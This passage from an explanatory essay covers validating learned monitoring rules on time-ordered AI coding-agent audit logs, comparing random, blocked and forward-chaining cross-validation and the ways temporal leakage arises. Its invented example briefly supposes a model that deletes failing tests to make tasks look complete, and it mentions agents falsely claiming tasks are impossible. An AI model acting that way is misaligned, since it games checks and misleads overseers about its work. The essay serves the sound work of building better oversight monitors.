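# Validating rules learned from time-ordered AI audit records: blocked and forward-chaining cross-validation

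## Audit records, learned rules and what validation estimates

Cross-validation estimates how well a statistical model will perform on data not used to fit it. The analyst holds back part of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores it on the held-back part, and repeats this until every part has been held back once. The method is simplest when the order of the data doesn't matter, as in a random sample of voters. Order does matter for monitoring records from AI systems. A company that runs a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision) collects these records day after day, across successive versions of the model, and wants to use them to help catch next month's violations. Practitioners disagree about how to split such records for validation, and the choice can determine whether a rule looks good or poor.

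### What an audit record holds

An *audit record* is one dated entry in a monitoring log. It holds a description of what an AI system did, the features a program computed from that description, and the verdict on whether the system broke the organisation's policy.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, defines a "log" as any record that the use of an AI system generates: prompts, responses, reasoning, tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a command line) and their outputs, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) gathered 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud coding agents from May 2025 to September 2026, with about 75 million log entries. A session is one execution of an agent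 on a task. Nearly every session has a field for the event that triggered it, but for 25.3% of sessions the log does not show which model ran, so they cannot be sorted by model version from the log alone.

Logs of this kind lack a verdict, and the record format has to be designed to include one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* treats audit as evidence for someone who must work out, perhaps much later, what a system did and under whose authority. It gives every decision one record, in a fixed schema, with cryptographic protection against later changes. The schema in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) adds the history of the review: the outcome, the scores before and after review, each human edit, the reviewer's name, and the versions of the model and the prompt. Few organisations are likely to have all this. *Decision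 Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed existing formats and found none that held everything needed for a later reconstruction, including human overrides and timing data.

Timing data matter most for validation. Each record needs both the date of the session and the date of the verdict, because a rule can be learned only from verdicts that already exist.

### Monitoring, auditing and late verdicts

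Verdicts come late because some policies concern events that unfold over time. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a policy that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. An agent that has not paid an invoice on the day it arrives has neither complied with the policy nor violated it. The paper's framework therefore allows three verdicts at any moment, which are satisfied, violated, and "not violated or satisfied yet". If the policy has no deadline, no finite log can prove a violation, because the company could still pay later. An organisation that wants a yes or no must set a deadline. The *outcome window* is the time after a record during which events may still decide its verdict.

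Alamdari and colleagues also separate monitoring from auditing. A monitor runs alongside the system and judges it from the history so far, while an auditor examines historical logs. In their formal version, a monitor computes a function that maps a sequence of inputs and outputs to a verdict. A log auditor computes the same function for the first step, then for the first two, and so on to the end of the log. Any monitor can thus serve as an auditor if someone replays the log to it, but a human reviewer who reads the whole log before deciding cannot serve as a monitor.

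A learned rule is used as a monitor, so it can rely only on information from the past. But it learns from verdicts that reviewers reached as auditors, with hindsight, and careless validation can let the rule use some of that hindsight.

### Who keeps the logs, and how rules come out of them

Some organisations keep logs because the law will require it. Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which applies from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the category of system, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For certain biometric systems, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This list does not include whether the match was correct. The Act also requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least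 six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

AI developers also keep logs for their own purposes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. Many of those conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system. Real violations can therefore be very rare, and the ones in the log may not be typical.

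A *learned rule* is any model fitted to audit records in order to flag new ones. It might be a decision tree, a short list of if-then conditions, or a linear probe (a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations) with a threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, give a readable example. They ran a coding agent on 300 programming tasks, labelled each run by whether it succeeded, and built a pool of 5,356 simple yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a tool had failed or the agent had repeated an action. Using 180 of the runs, they searched over combinations of conditions and selected seven rules that use ten conditions in total. On the other 120 runs, the resulting monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded.

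In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compressed each collection of agent runs into a small state machine, a diagram of which action follows which, and used features computed from it to predict failure. The best AUROC on held-out runs was 0.94, meaning a randomly chosen failing run was ranked as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time.

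Chen and colleagues split their runs at random. They state that their guarantees assume future runs do not differ systematically from observed runs within each class (successes and failures). This assumption is reasonable for a fixed set of benchmark tasks, but much harder to justify for a live log.

### An invented log

The following log is invented. No organisation kept it, and its round numbers only serve to make the arithmetic easy.

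A company logs a coding agent for 12 months of 30 days each. The agent runs 1,000 sessions a month, and 2% of them violate policy, or 20 a month and 240 in all. The company replaces the underlying model at the start of month 5 and again at the start of month 9, so each of the three versions accounts for 4,000 sessions and 80 violations. Each session's features cover the previous 7 days (the *lookback window*), and its verdict depends on events up to 14 days afterwards. The company waits 14 days after the last session before counting violations, so all 240 verdicts are final.

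One record from this log might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use in validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of session | Day 200 | Places the record before or after a cut-off |
| System version | Second model | Separates the current model's records from older ones |
| Account | Team 14 | Links sessions by the same users |
| Features | 31 failed commands in 7 days, and others | Input to the rule |
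| Verdict | Violation | What the rule has to predict |
| Date of verdict | Day 214 | Shows when the rule could first have learned from it |

The learned rule is a decision tree. It applies yes-or-no tests to each session's features until the session reaches a leaf, which determines whether the session is flagged. If the company had kept logs for only six months, the minimum under European law, it would have 120 violations to learn from, and the logs would cover one change of model instead of two.

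### Training error, held-out error and future error

Scoring a rule requires a loss, which assigns a penalty to each mistake. Giving every mistake the same penalty works badly when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of a month's 1,000 sessions contain violations, and a tree catches 15 of them but raises 60 false alarms. It is wrong on 65 sessions, or 6.5%, while a tree that never flags anything is wrong on only 2%. If the penalty is 1 for a missed violation and 0.05 for a false alarm, the first tree does better, with an average loss of 0.008 per session against 0.020.

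*Training error* is the average loss on the records used to fit the rule. It understates the rule's error on new records, sometimes severely. A tree with enough leaves can give each of the 240 violations its own leaf and reach a training error of zero by memorising the log. Even in least-squares regression with n records, p features and a correct model, the expected squared error in training is only (n − p − 1)/(n + p + 1) of the expected squared error on fresh outcomes. With 100 records and 20 features, the ratio is about 65%.

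*Held-out error* is the average loss on records that the fitting did not touch. In k-fold cross-validation the analyst divides the n records into k parts, or folds, and tests each fold with a rule fitted on the others:

CV = (1/n) Σ L(f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ denotes the features of record i, yᵢ its verdict, L the loss, and f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the rule fitted without the fold that contains record i. If the invented log is split into ten folds, each has 1,200 sessions and an average of 24 violations.

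What the company wants to know is the *future error*. If f is the rule it fitted at time T, and m records arrive after T during the period in which it means to use the rule, then

Future error = (1/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over those m later records. The two formulas look alike, and it is easy to read the first as an estimate of the second. They differ in two respects. The rules in the first formula learned from only part of the log (nine tenths of it, with ten folds), which usually makes them slightly worse than the final rule. The more serious difference is that the first sum runs over old records and the second over new ones. Whether one can replace the other depends on how the records relate to each other and to the date.

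### Dependence and drift

Textbook cross-validation supposes that records are independent draws from one unchanging source. Logs can break either half of that.

Independence fails when records close in time resemble each other. *Autocorrelation* at lag h is the correlation between a series and the same series h steps later. The invented log has some autocorrelation by construction, because two sessions by the same team, one day apart, draw their features from weeks that share six days. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only approximate for agent runs. They found that dependence raised the number of runs needed to recover the state machine by about 11% on average. That increase is mild, but we can infer little from it about the error of a rule that predicts verdicts.

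The source of the records may also change. A process is *stationary* if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date, and *drift* is change over time in the records or in how their features relate to the verdicts. Autocorrelation is easy to confuse with drift but can occur without it. For example, a log in which busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks can still be stationary, as long as a busy spell is as likely in month 2 as in month 11.

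Audit records can drift even when the AI system doesn't change. In the GitHub data, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between 24 November and 8 December 2025 began with a request for a code review, a type that is rare at all other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions, so the agents' behavior may not have changed. A rule fitted in early December would still have been based on a mix of sessions that disappeared within days.

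Verdicts can also drift. Dubois and colleagues describe how to build a scanner, an automated check that looks for a pattern in logs, using refusals as their worked example. After comparing its output with human labels, they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that give up and claim the task is impossible. The correction was sensible, but if it were made in month 6 of a year-long log, identical behaviour would receive different verdicts before and after the change. They advise choosing records for human checking that cover different outcomes, levels of uncertainty and scanner categories, but they do not list dates. That is reasonable for learning whether a scanner reads the existing logs correctly, but estimating future error is a different aim.

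### Estimating an error and choosing a rule

People use validation to estimate a given rule's future error and to choose among candidate rules, and they often do both in one pass. The error estimate helps the company decide whether to rely on the rule and how many reviewers to hire. The choice among candidates might be between a tree with 5 leaves and a tree with 50.

Estimating a tree's future error requires an accurate number, but choosing between trees only requires ranking them correctly. Suppose tree A has a future error of 0.010 and tree B has one of 0.012. If validation understates both by 0.003, it gives 0.007 and 0.009, and the company still picks A. But if it understates B's error by 0.006, because B is more detailed and gains more from resemblances between training and test records, B scores 0.006 and the company picks B instead. Whether a splitting method's bias leads to a bad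 choice therefore depends on whether it affects all the candidates equally.

Choosing the tree with the best score also tends to make the estimate of its performance too high. For example, the company might test 20 trees on a single fold with 24 violations, when each tree would catch 75% of violations in the long run. Each would catch 18 on average. If their scores vary independently, there is a better than even chance that the best one catches at least 22, or 92%, and the company would pick that tree and report that figure. The usual remedy is to keep some records out of the choice and score only the chosen tree on them. This leaves fewer records to learn from, and a year yields only 240 violations.

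Random cross-validation shuffles the year's records into folds, so each test record has training records close to it in time. Blocked cross-validation holds out a contiguous stretch, such as month 6, and trains on records from before and after it. Forward-chaining validation trains on months 1 to 6, tests on month 7, and then moves the cut-off forward. Each method has serious defenders. They all have only past records to work with, and they disagree about which held-out records best represent future records.

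## How shuffling lets information leak

Random cross-validation never tests a rule on a record that helped to fit it, but information about the test record can reach the rule in other ways. In *Leakage in Data Mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In an audit log, the date determines which information is legitimate. *Temporal leakage* means fitting or choosing a rule using information that would not have existed when the rule had to be applied.

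Kaufman and colleagues classify leaks by whether the features or the training examples are illegitimate. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) contrasts this with a newer classification by statistical mechanism, but the older one is more useful here. In the invented log, reviewers judged Team 14's session from day 200 a violation on day 214. If someone also filled in the record's "account suspended" field on day 214, that field is an illegitimate feature, because no monitor could have read it on day 200. Even if a session from day 230 has only legitimate features, it is an illegitimate training example for a rule that has to judge sessions from day 200.

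A split determines which records a rule trains on without changing what those records contain. It can therefore remove illegitimate examples but not illegitimate features. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes illegitimate features as a design issue that is independent of the evaluation method.

### Neighbouring records

Between days 195 and 206, Team 14 used a faulty deployment script that led the agent to break policy in five sessions. The features include failed commands but not the script itself, and the overlapping lookback windows make the five records look much alike. When ten-fold cross-validation holds out one of the five, the chance that the other four are all in the same fold as it is about 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, the rule trains on at least one near-copy of the test record. By month 13 the team has fixed the script, so recognising its traces no longer helps.

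*REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, cites work on this "neighborhood bias" in recordings made close together in time. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning* that a study with 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people has only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. By the same reasoning, Team 14's five violations are closer to one example than to five. Reshuffling many times and averaging the scores makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove the leak.

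A short calculation gives the size of the effect under squared error. Code a violation as 1 and a harmless session as 0, and write the verdict on record i as

yᵢ = m(xᵢ) + eᵢ

where m(xᵢ) is the expected verdict given the features and eᵢ is noise with mean zero, meaning everything that the features leave out (such as the script). Let f be the rule fitted without record i. Holding the features fixed and expanding the square gives

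E[(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²] = E[(m(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²] + Var(eᵢ) − 2 Cov(eᵢ, f(xᵢ))

If another record has the same features, and its noise has the same variance but is independent of the training data, its expected error has the same first two terms but not the third. The expected held-out error of record i is therefore lower than that of the independent record by 2 Cov(eᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

It may seem that this covariance has to be zero, because record i played no part in fitting f. But its neighbours did. Many rules predict by averaging training outcomes, so that f(xᵢ) = Σ wᵢⱼ yⱼ, where the sum runs over the training records j and the weights depend only on features. For these rules

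Cov(eᵢ, f(xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

A tree leaf with 10 training records gives each of them a weight of 1/10. If three of them come from the days of the faulty script, their noise has a correlation of 0.5 with eᵢ, and the other seven are unrelated, the covariance is 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 times the noise variance. The held-out error is then too low by 0.30 times the noise variance. In a leaf of 100 records with the same three neighbours the shortfall is only 0.03, which is one reason leakage favours detailed rules. (A real tree also uses the verdicts to choose its leaves, so its weights depend on the outcomes. The expression in terms of Cov(eᵢ, f(xᵢ)) still holds for such a tree, but the weighted sum is only an approximation.)

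Future records may also be related to the training data, so an independent record is not always the right comparison. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) derives the general formula for the bias of cross-validation when rules are linear in the outcomes. The bias is twice the difference between the weighted sum of covariances for a held-out record, averaged over the log, and the same sum for a future record. If future records are as closely related to the training data as held-out ones are, the two sums cancel and cross-validation is unbiased. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends this condition to other losses.

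So correlation within the log isn't enough to make shuffling misleading. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of a climate map built from scattered measurements. Ordinary cross-validation works for filling in unmeasured places in the same year, but is biased for mapping next year's climate. The company with the coding agent has the second kind of problem, because it wants to judge future sessions.

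### Copying the last value

The same error can reverse the ranking of two rules. Suppose a daily series has a known mean μ and variance s², and each day's deviation from the mean is 0.9 times the previous day's deviation plus a fresh shock. This is a first-order autoregressive series, and values h days apart have correlation 0.9ʰ. One rule copies the latest available value and another always predicts μ. When the latest value is h days old, the expected squared error of copying is

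2s²(1 − 0.9ʰ)

while the error of predicting the mean is s² at every distance.

| Age of the copied value | Error of copying | Error of predicting the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.20 s² | s² |
| 6 days | 0.94 s² | s² |
| 7 days | 1.04 s² | s² |
| 14 days | 1.54 s² | s² |
| 30 days | 1.92 s² | s² |

Copying is an averaging rule that puts a weight of 1 on a single record. Its error would be 2s² if the held-out value were independent of the copied one. But the covariance between consecutive days is 0.9s², which lowers the error by twice that amount, 1.8s², to the 0.2s² in the first row.

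With ten shuffled folds, the preceding day is in the training data nine times out of ten. When it isn't, the rule copies an earlier day. Its average error over all days is about 0.22 s², so shuffled cross-validation ranks copying far ahead of predicting the mean. That ranking is wrong for a forecast 30 days ahead, where copying has nearly twice the error of predicting the mean.

The shuffled ranking would be correct for someone who forecasts one day ahead and learns each value immediately. A company that waits 14 days for final verdicts can't forecast verdicts this way. Even for today's sessions, its newest final verdict is 14 days old, and by then copying is already the worse rule. Multiplying the last known deviation by 0.9ʰ and adding μ gives a better forecast than either rule, so how much weight a recent value should get depends on how old it will be when the rule is used.

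### Training on a later regime

The company replaced its first model on day 121. If the second model sometimes deletes failing tests to make a task look complete, and the first never did, a real monitor on day 125 would have had no examples of this violation to train on, because it could have used only the first model's sessions. With ten shuffled folds, the rule tested on day 125 has been trained on about 3,600 of the second model's 4,000 sessions and 72 of its 80 violations. Its score therefore measures how well it catches a kind of violation that was in its training data, although the violation would have been new to a real monitor.

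*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) lists this as a type of leakage. If the test data come from before the training data, the analyst has built the model with data "from the future". Unlike the leak from the faulty script, this one can occur even when test records have no close neighbours in the training data. The second model's sessions from month 8 share no lookback days with day 125, but training on them can still produce a rule based on deleted tests.

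The covariance formula also doesn't measure the damage from a change of regime. It compares two records with the same features and the same expected verdict, but a new model may change both the features and what they imply. Rabinowicz and Rosset say their theorems don't cover future records from a different distribution, including forecasts beyond the dates in the data, and leave that case to further research. We therefore can't rely on their method for correcting the bias of ordinary cross-validation after a change of regime.

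### Features computed over the whole history

Analysts often rescale features before fitting a rule, for example by subtracting the average. Say the average number of failed commands per lookback window was 10 under the first model and rose to 30 under the third, with an average of 20 over the year. On day 50, a session with 20 failed commands had twice the normal number. If the company subtracts the whole year's average, the same session looks ordinary, because ten months of later records have raised the average.

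In experiments this mistake has usually been harmless. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) compared scaling on all the data with scaling on the training data alone, and found that the average AUROC changed by about 0.01 percentage points, with no sign of inflation. Roth tested nine conditions of this general kind, including scaling, and none inflated AUROC by more than 0.005 (half a percentage point). Both used random splits, so their results don't show what happens when a feature's average drifts and the rule has to work on later records.

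Features that summarise verdicts are more dangerous. The company might add each team's violation rate over the year as a feature. If a team has only two sessions in the log, the verdict on the test session accounts for half of that feature. Sharma tested this by assigning records to categories at random and using each category's average outcome over the full dataset as a feature. This worthless feature raised the AUROC of a logistic regression by 5.87 percentage points when categories had about two records each, and still raised it by 0.61 points when they had about fifty.

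The "account suspended" field leaks the verdict even more directly, because the suspension is a consequence of the verdict. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that such leaks often have a temporal component, since an action's consequences become known only after the moment of prediction.

Careful splitting doesn't remove such features. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and kept all of a patient's measurements in the same fold. The predictors were mostly noise, and the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. Adding each patient's own share of positive outcomes as a feature raised it to 0.92 with the same folds. The demonstration is deliberately extreme, but a team's violation rate over the whole year leaks outcomes in the same way.

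### Verdicts that arrive or change later

Even a split by date can leak information through the verdicts. Suppose the company trains on months 1 to 6, which end on day 180, and tests on month 7. On day 175 the agent leaves a password in a public file. An intruder uses the password on day 185, which leads reviewers to judge the day 175 session a violation. The intrusion also causes failed commands and further violations in sessions on day 185. An event in the test period therefore affects both the training verdict for day 175 and the test verdicts.

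On day 180, the company had final verdicts only for sessions up to day 166, so the last 14 days of training data contained about 467 sessions and 9 violations whose verdicts weren't yet final. Shuffling makes overlap between training and test outcome windows much more common, because nearly every test session then has training sessions just before and just after it.

Revised verdicts can carry information back much further. A reviewer might clear a session from day 100, and an investigation on day 300 might then uncover the method the agent used. The reviewers then change the old verdict to a violation. If the database keeps only the latest verdict, a rule learned from the records of months 1 to 6 also reflects a discovery made in month 10. The same happens if reviewers widen a definition, as Dubois and colleagues did for refusals, and then relabel old records.

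### Violations and harmless records from different dates

To save storage, the company might keep every violation but delete harmless sessions after 30 days. At the end of the year it would have 240 violations spread over twelve months and 980 harmless sessions, all from month 12. If the agent's software also gets a new version number every month, a tree can flag every session whose version number isn't that of month 12. In shuffled cross-validation it catches 220 of the 240 violations, or 92%, with no false alarms.

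In month 13 the version number changes again, and this tree flags all 1,000 sessions, 980 of them harmless. A tree that instead flags version numbers older than month 12's gets the same cross-validation score but flags nothing in month 13. Both trees have learned the date and nothing about violations. Shuffling conceals this because every fold has the same mix of old violations and recent harmless sessions.

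Deleting the version column may not be enough, because typical session lengths, log formats and numbers of failed commands can also reveal the date. Korkmaz describes the equivalent problem in laboratory data, where a model can use a sample's processing batch as a substitute for the outcome if the outcomes are unevenly spread across batches.

### What a better split can repair

Holding out contiguous stretches of time removes much of the leakage from neighbouring records, and leaving a gap between training and test data removes most of what remains at the edges. But if the training data can include records from after the test period, information about the later regime still leaks into training. Fixing the other leaks means changing the records themselves or how the company processes them.

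| Source of leakage | Change to the split | Change to the records or processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-copies close in time | Contiguous test periods with a gap | None, if the gap is long enough |
| Later regime | Train only on earlier records | None |
| Scaler fitted to the whole year | Train only on earlier records | Refit the scaler on each training set |
| Verdict summaries and later consequences | No split is sufficient | Recompute features as of each session's date |
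| Overlapping outcome windows | Leave a gap at least as long as the outcome window | Dates of verdicts, to check the gap |
| Revised verdicts | No split is sufficient | Keep every version of a verdict with its date |
| Violations and harmless sessions from different dates | No split is sufficient | Sample both from the same dates |

*Leakage in data mining* (2012), the later journal version of Kaufman and colleagues' paper, likewise recommends managing the data in a particular way, then strictly separating learning from predicting. For the team violation rate on day 200, the company would count only verdicts that existed by then, which excludes the final verdicts on all sessions after day 186. For revised verdicts, it would train on each verdict as it stood at the cut-off but score the rule against the latest version. The training data then match what the company knew at the time, while the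 score reflects its best judgement of what happened.

These dates are easy to get wrong in code. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, reports using automated tests to check for features that relied on information from after the decision. The tests found defects that human review had missed. A company could run a similar check on its own log by picking a session at random, deleting everything dated after it, and recomputing the session's features. If a feature's value changes, that feature relied on later information.

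No such test can restore records that the company has deleted. If the company still has harmless sessions only from month 12, it can compare violations with harmless sessions from the same dates only in that month, which contains just 20 violations.

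## The case for ordinary random cross-validation

Shuffling doesn't always mislead. In the last section's daily series, it gave the right ranking for forecasts one day ahead. More generally, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary shuffled k-fold cross-validation can be used with purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated.

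### The argument for autoregressive models

Suppose an analyst wants to predict a daily number from the two days before it. She turns the series into a table with one row per day. In the row for day 10, the target is that day's value and the features are the values on days 8 and 9. The row for day 11 uses the values on days 9 and 10 as features. She then assigns the rows to folds at random.

The argument assumes that the series is stationary, that values older than those in the row add nothing to the prediction, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship or come close to it. Each value is then m(x) + e, where m(x) is the expected value given the row's features and e is a shock unpredictable from past values. Shocks on different days are therefore uncorrelated.

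Overlap between neighbouring rows is harmless unless the training rows contain information about the held-out row's shock. The rows for days 10 and 11 both contain the value for day 9, for example, but a real forecaster on day 11 would also know that value. If we treat the features as fixed and the shocks are uncorrelated, every term in the last section's covariance sum is zero. The argument also relies on stationarity, which means that old rows come from the same distribution as next month's rows.

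The other worry is that the model trains on later days than those it is tested on. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), which Bergmeir co-wrote, answers that a held-out value is a missing value in the middle of the series. A well-fitted autoregressive model predicts it from the earlier values in its row, just as it would predict tomorrow's value. This doesn't apply to models that carry an internal state along the series, such as recurrent neural networks, because removing random values disrupts that state.

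On 360 days of the last section's daily series, a rule that always predicts the estimated mean leaves errors that are strongly correlated from day to day, and shuffled cross-validation understates its error by about 10% of the variance s². A rule that also uses the previous day's value leaves only each day's new shock as error, and shuffling gives an estimate close to its true error of 0.19 s². So in this setting, shuffling makes the rule that is too simple look more accurate than it is.

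Ordinary cross-validation is also safe for a model that uses five lags where one would do, because the model's errors are still uncorrelated. Cross-validation then correctly penalizes the extra lags. Bergmeir and colleagues consider this the usual situation in machine learning, where models tend to be more flexible than necessary. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes the opposite case, in which a misspecified model leaves correlated errors and ordinary cross-validation fails.

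### A remaining bias in short series

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the step that treats features as fixed. When the analyst holds out day 10, that day's value is removed from the training targets but remains in the training data as a feature of day 11. The shock on day 10 can therefore affect the fitted model even if it is uncorrelated with every other shock. Lusompa uses a model with one lag to show that uncorrelated shocks do not guarantee an unbiased score. The bias can differ between candidate models, so it could change which one the analyst picks.

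The objection is correct, but Lusompa doesn't estimate the size of the bias, and he notes that under general conditions it vanishes as the series grows. For a long series, I expect it to matter much less than the correlated errors of an underfitted model. It is still unclear how much the bias matters for a short series, where the defenders most want to use shuffling.

### The simulation and its re-run

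Bergmeir and colleagues supported the theory with a simulation, which Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) describe and repeat in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*. The simulation uses three stationary processes and runs 1,000 trials of each, with a new series of 200 values in every trial. In the first process, each value depends on the previous three. The second is a moving average, in which each value combines the current random shock with part of the previous one. The third is a seasonal process with a lag of 12, fitted to monthly accidental deaths in the United States.

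Bergmeir and colleagues report that k-fold performed well compared with a test on the end of the series and a form of cross-validation that drops training rows close to the test rows. In their re-run, Cerqueira and colleagues used the first 70% of each series to estimate a model's error and the last 30% to measure its actual error. They gave the model five lags and ranked 11 estimation methods by how close their estimates came to the actual error.

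| Process | What five lags capture | Result of the re-run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three lags | Everything relevant | Forward-chaining in blocks ranked best |
| Moving average | An approximation | Cross-validation ranked best, forward-chaining worst |
| Seasonal, lag 12 | Not the seasonal term | Methods ranked close together |

Cross-validation generally beat a single test on the end of the series in all three processes, which confirms the original finding. But the single test is a weak comparison because, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out, it depends on one stretch of data, while cross-validation averages over several folds. When they let the past-to-future methods use several test periods too, whether cross-validation did better depended on the process. Average ranks also don't show how much more accurate the winning method was.

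All of this concerns stationary series. On real series that drift, the same researchers found shuffling much less reliable.

### Few violations

Shuffling is attractive in practice because it uses every record for both training and testing. That matters for the invented log, which has 240 violations. Suppose a rule catches 75% of violations in the long run, and the company wants to estimate that percentage.

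| Validation | Violations in training | Violations tested | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten random folds | About 216 | 240 | ±5 points |
| Forward-chaining, months 7 to 12 | 120 to 220 | 120 | ±8 points |
| Month 12 only | 220 | 20 | ±19 points |

With a margin of 19 points, the company can hardly tell a good rule from a mediocre one. The first forward-chaining test also judges a rule trained on 120 violations, although the company will deploy one trained on 240. The resulting score may be too pessimistic. (The margins treat violations as independent. Team 14's five count for little more than one, so the true margins are wider in every row.)

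*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* accordingly recommends k-fold for short series, provided the analyst deals with drift and with correlation in the residuals, and usually prefers forward-chaining for longer ones. Cerqueira and colleagues tested for this advantage by varying the length of their simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values, and found no noticeable effect on how accurately the methods estimated error. This is evidence against the argument when it is applied to numerical series, in which every value is informative. It is weaker evidence when the data are violations, since 200 sessions from the invented log would contain only about four violations.

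However, efficiency is a better argument against forward-chaining than against blocked folds. Ten contiguous folds also test all 240 violations and lose only the records in the gaps. *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (Bergmeir and Benítez, 2012) compared six procedures on four kinds of model and found no practical harm from the theoretical flaws of cross-validation. It still proposed blocked folds as the standard, because they use all the data and avoid the theoretical problems.

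### Checking the residuals

Defenders of shuffling offer a way to check that a model's errors are uncorrelated. In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman document a function in the R programming language that runs the cross-validation and then applies a Ljung-Box test to the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values). They warn that if the test is significant, the model is underfitting and its cross-validated errors should not be used.

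The test adds up the squared correlations between the residuals and the same residuals some steps earlier:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₕ² / (n − h)

Here n is the number of residuals, rₕ is their correlation at lag h, and the sum runs from lag 1 to a chosen maximum, which is 24 by default in the R function. If the residuals are uncorrelated, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are lags. With 24 lags, Q then exceeds 36.4 about 5% of the time.

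To run the test on the decision tree, the company would collect each session's held-out prediction, which is the share of training sessions in its leaf that were violations. A violation in a leaf with a 10% share has a residual of 0.9, and a harmless session in the same leaf has a residual of −0.1. The company would then put the sessions back in date order, add up the residuals for each day, and compute Q from the 360 daily totals.

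The number of lags affects how often the test misses correlation. If consecutive days had a true correlation of 0.20, and none at longer lags, Q would average about 38 with 24 lags, and the test would miss the problem nearly half the time. With a single lag, Q would average about 15 against a cut-off of 3.84, so the test would rarely miss it. The company should therefore try a few short lags as well as the default.

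Even a well-chosen number of lags would not reveal Team 14's faulty script. If the tree predicts the log's average risk of 2% for the five sessions, each pair of them adds only about 0.004 to the correlation at one lag, while chance moves each correlation by about 0.05. Ordering sessions by account and comparing each with the team's previous one would be more sensitive. But across the whole log, chance would produce about five adjacent pairs of violations, and the faulty script would add at most four. Because violations are so rare, passing this test is weak evidence that a rule's errors are uncorrelated.

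A rule can also pass because the test uses the wrong forecast horizon. If the copying rule predicts each day from the previous day, its consecutive errors have a correlation of only −0.05, and with 360 days it would usually pass. Passing is not evidence that the rule forecasts well 14 days ahead, where copying does worse than predicting the mean.

When the test fails, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends improving the model, for example by adding lags, because correlated residuals mean the model is not using all the available information. This is good advice whichever split the company prefers.

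### Filling in past verdicts

Some rules fill in missing past verdicts rather than predict future ones. Suppose a database fault destroys the verdicts on 1,000 sessions scattered at random over the year, and the company wants to identify the violations so that it can notify the affected customers. About 20 of the sessions were violations. A rule for this task can legitimately use sessions from before and after each missing verdict, including near-copies. If one of Team 14's five verdicts is missing, the other four are good evidence about it.

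Random cross-validation imitates this task well because it hides verdicts the same way the fault destroyed them. The correlation between neighbouring records then helps the rule as much in practice as in the test.

Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, looks for leakage in models that learn how a small drone moves from short windows cut out of longer flight recordings. He accepts that a score from randomly split windows may be valid for random windows, though it may mislead anyone who wants to predict a new flight. He replaced 4,000 of 16,000 training windows with windows from the test flights. The average position error after one second fell by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, but the 95% interval for the difference just included zero, and the result was negative by the rule he had fixed in advance.

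That result gives the defenders some support, since about 90% of the added windows came from the same stretches of flight on which he tested the models. But with only 26 test flights, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment doesn't show that the effect is absent, because the intervals at half a second and two seconds excluded zero.

The company also has to check why verdicts are missing. If reviewers were away for all of month 6, only the unjudged sessions at the edges of that month have judged neighbours, and holding out whole months would imitate the gap better. If reviewers skipped sessions that looked harmless, the judged sessions differ from the unjudged ones, and reshuffling the judged sessions can't correct for that.

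### The assumptions in the invented log

For predicting next month's violations, the invented log breaks all the main assumptions of the autoregressive argument. The recurring accounts break the assumption of uncorrelated errors, because the tree makes related mistakes on all the sessions that Team 14's script affected. The company may be able to fix this by adding the missing information, such as an identifier for each deployment script, once someone knows what to add. The team's recent verdicts, the natural autoregressive addition, would arrive too late, because a session on day 195 gets its final verdict on day 209 and the last of the five violations happened by day 206.

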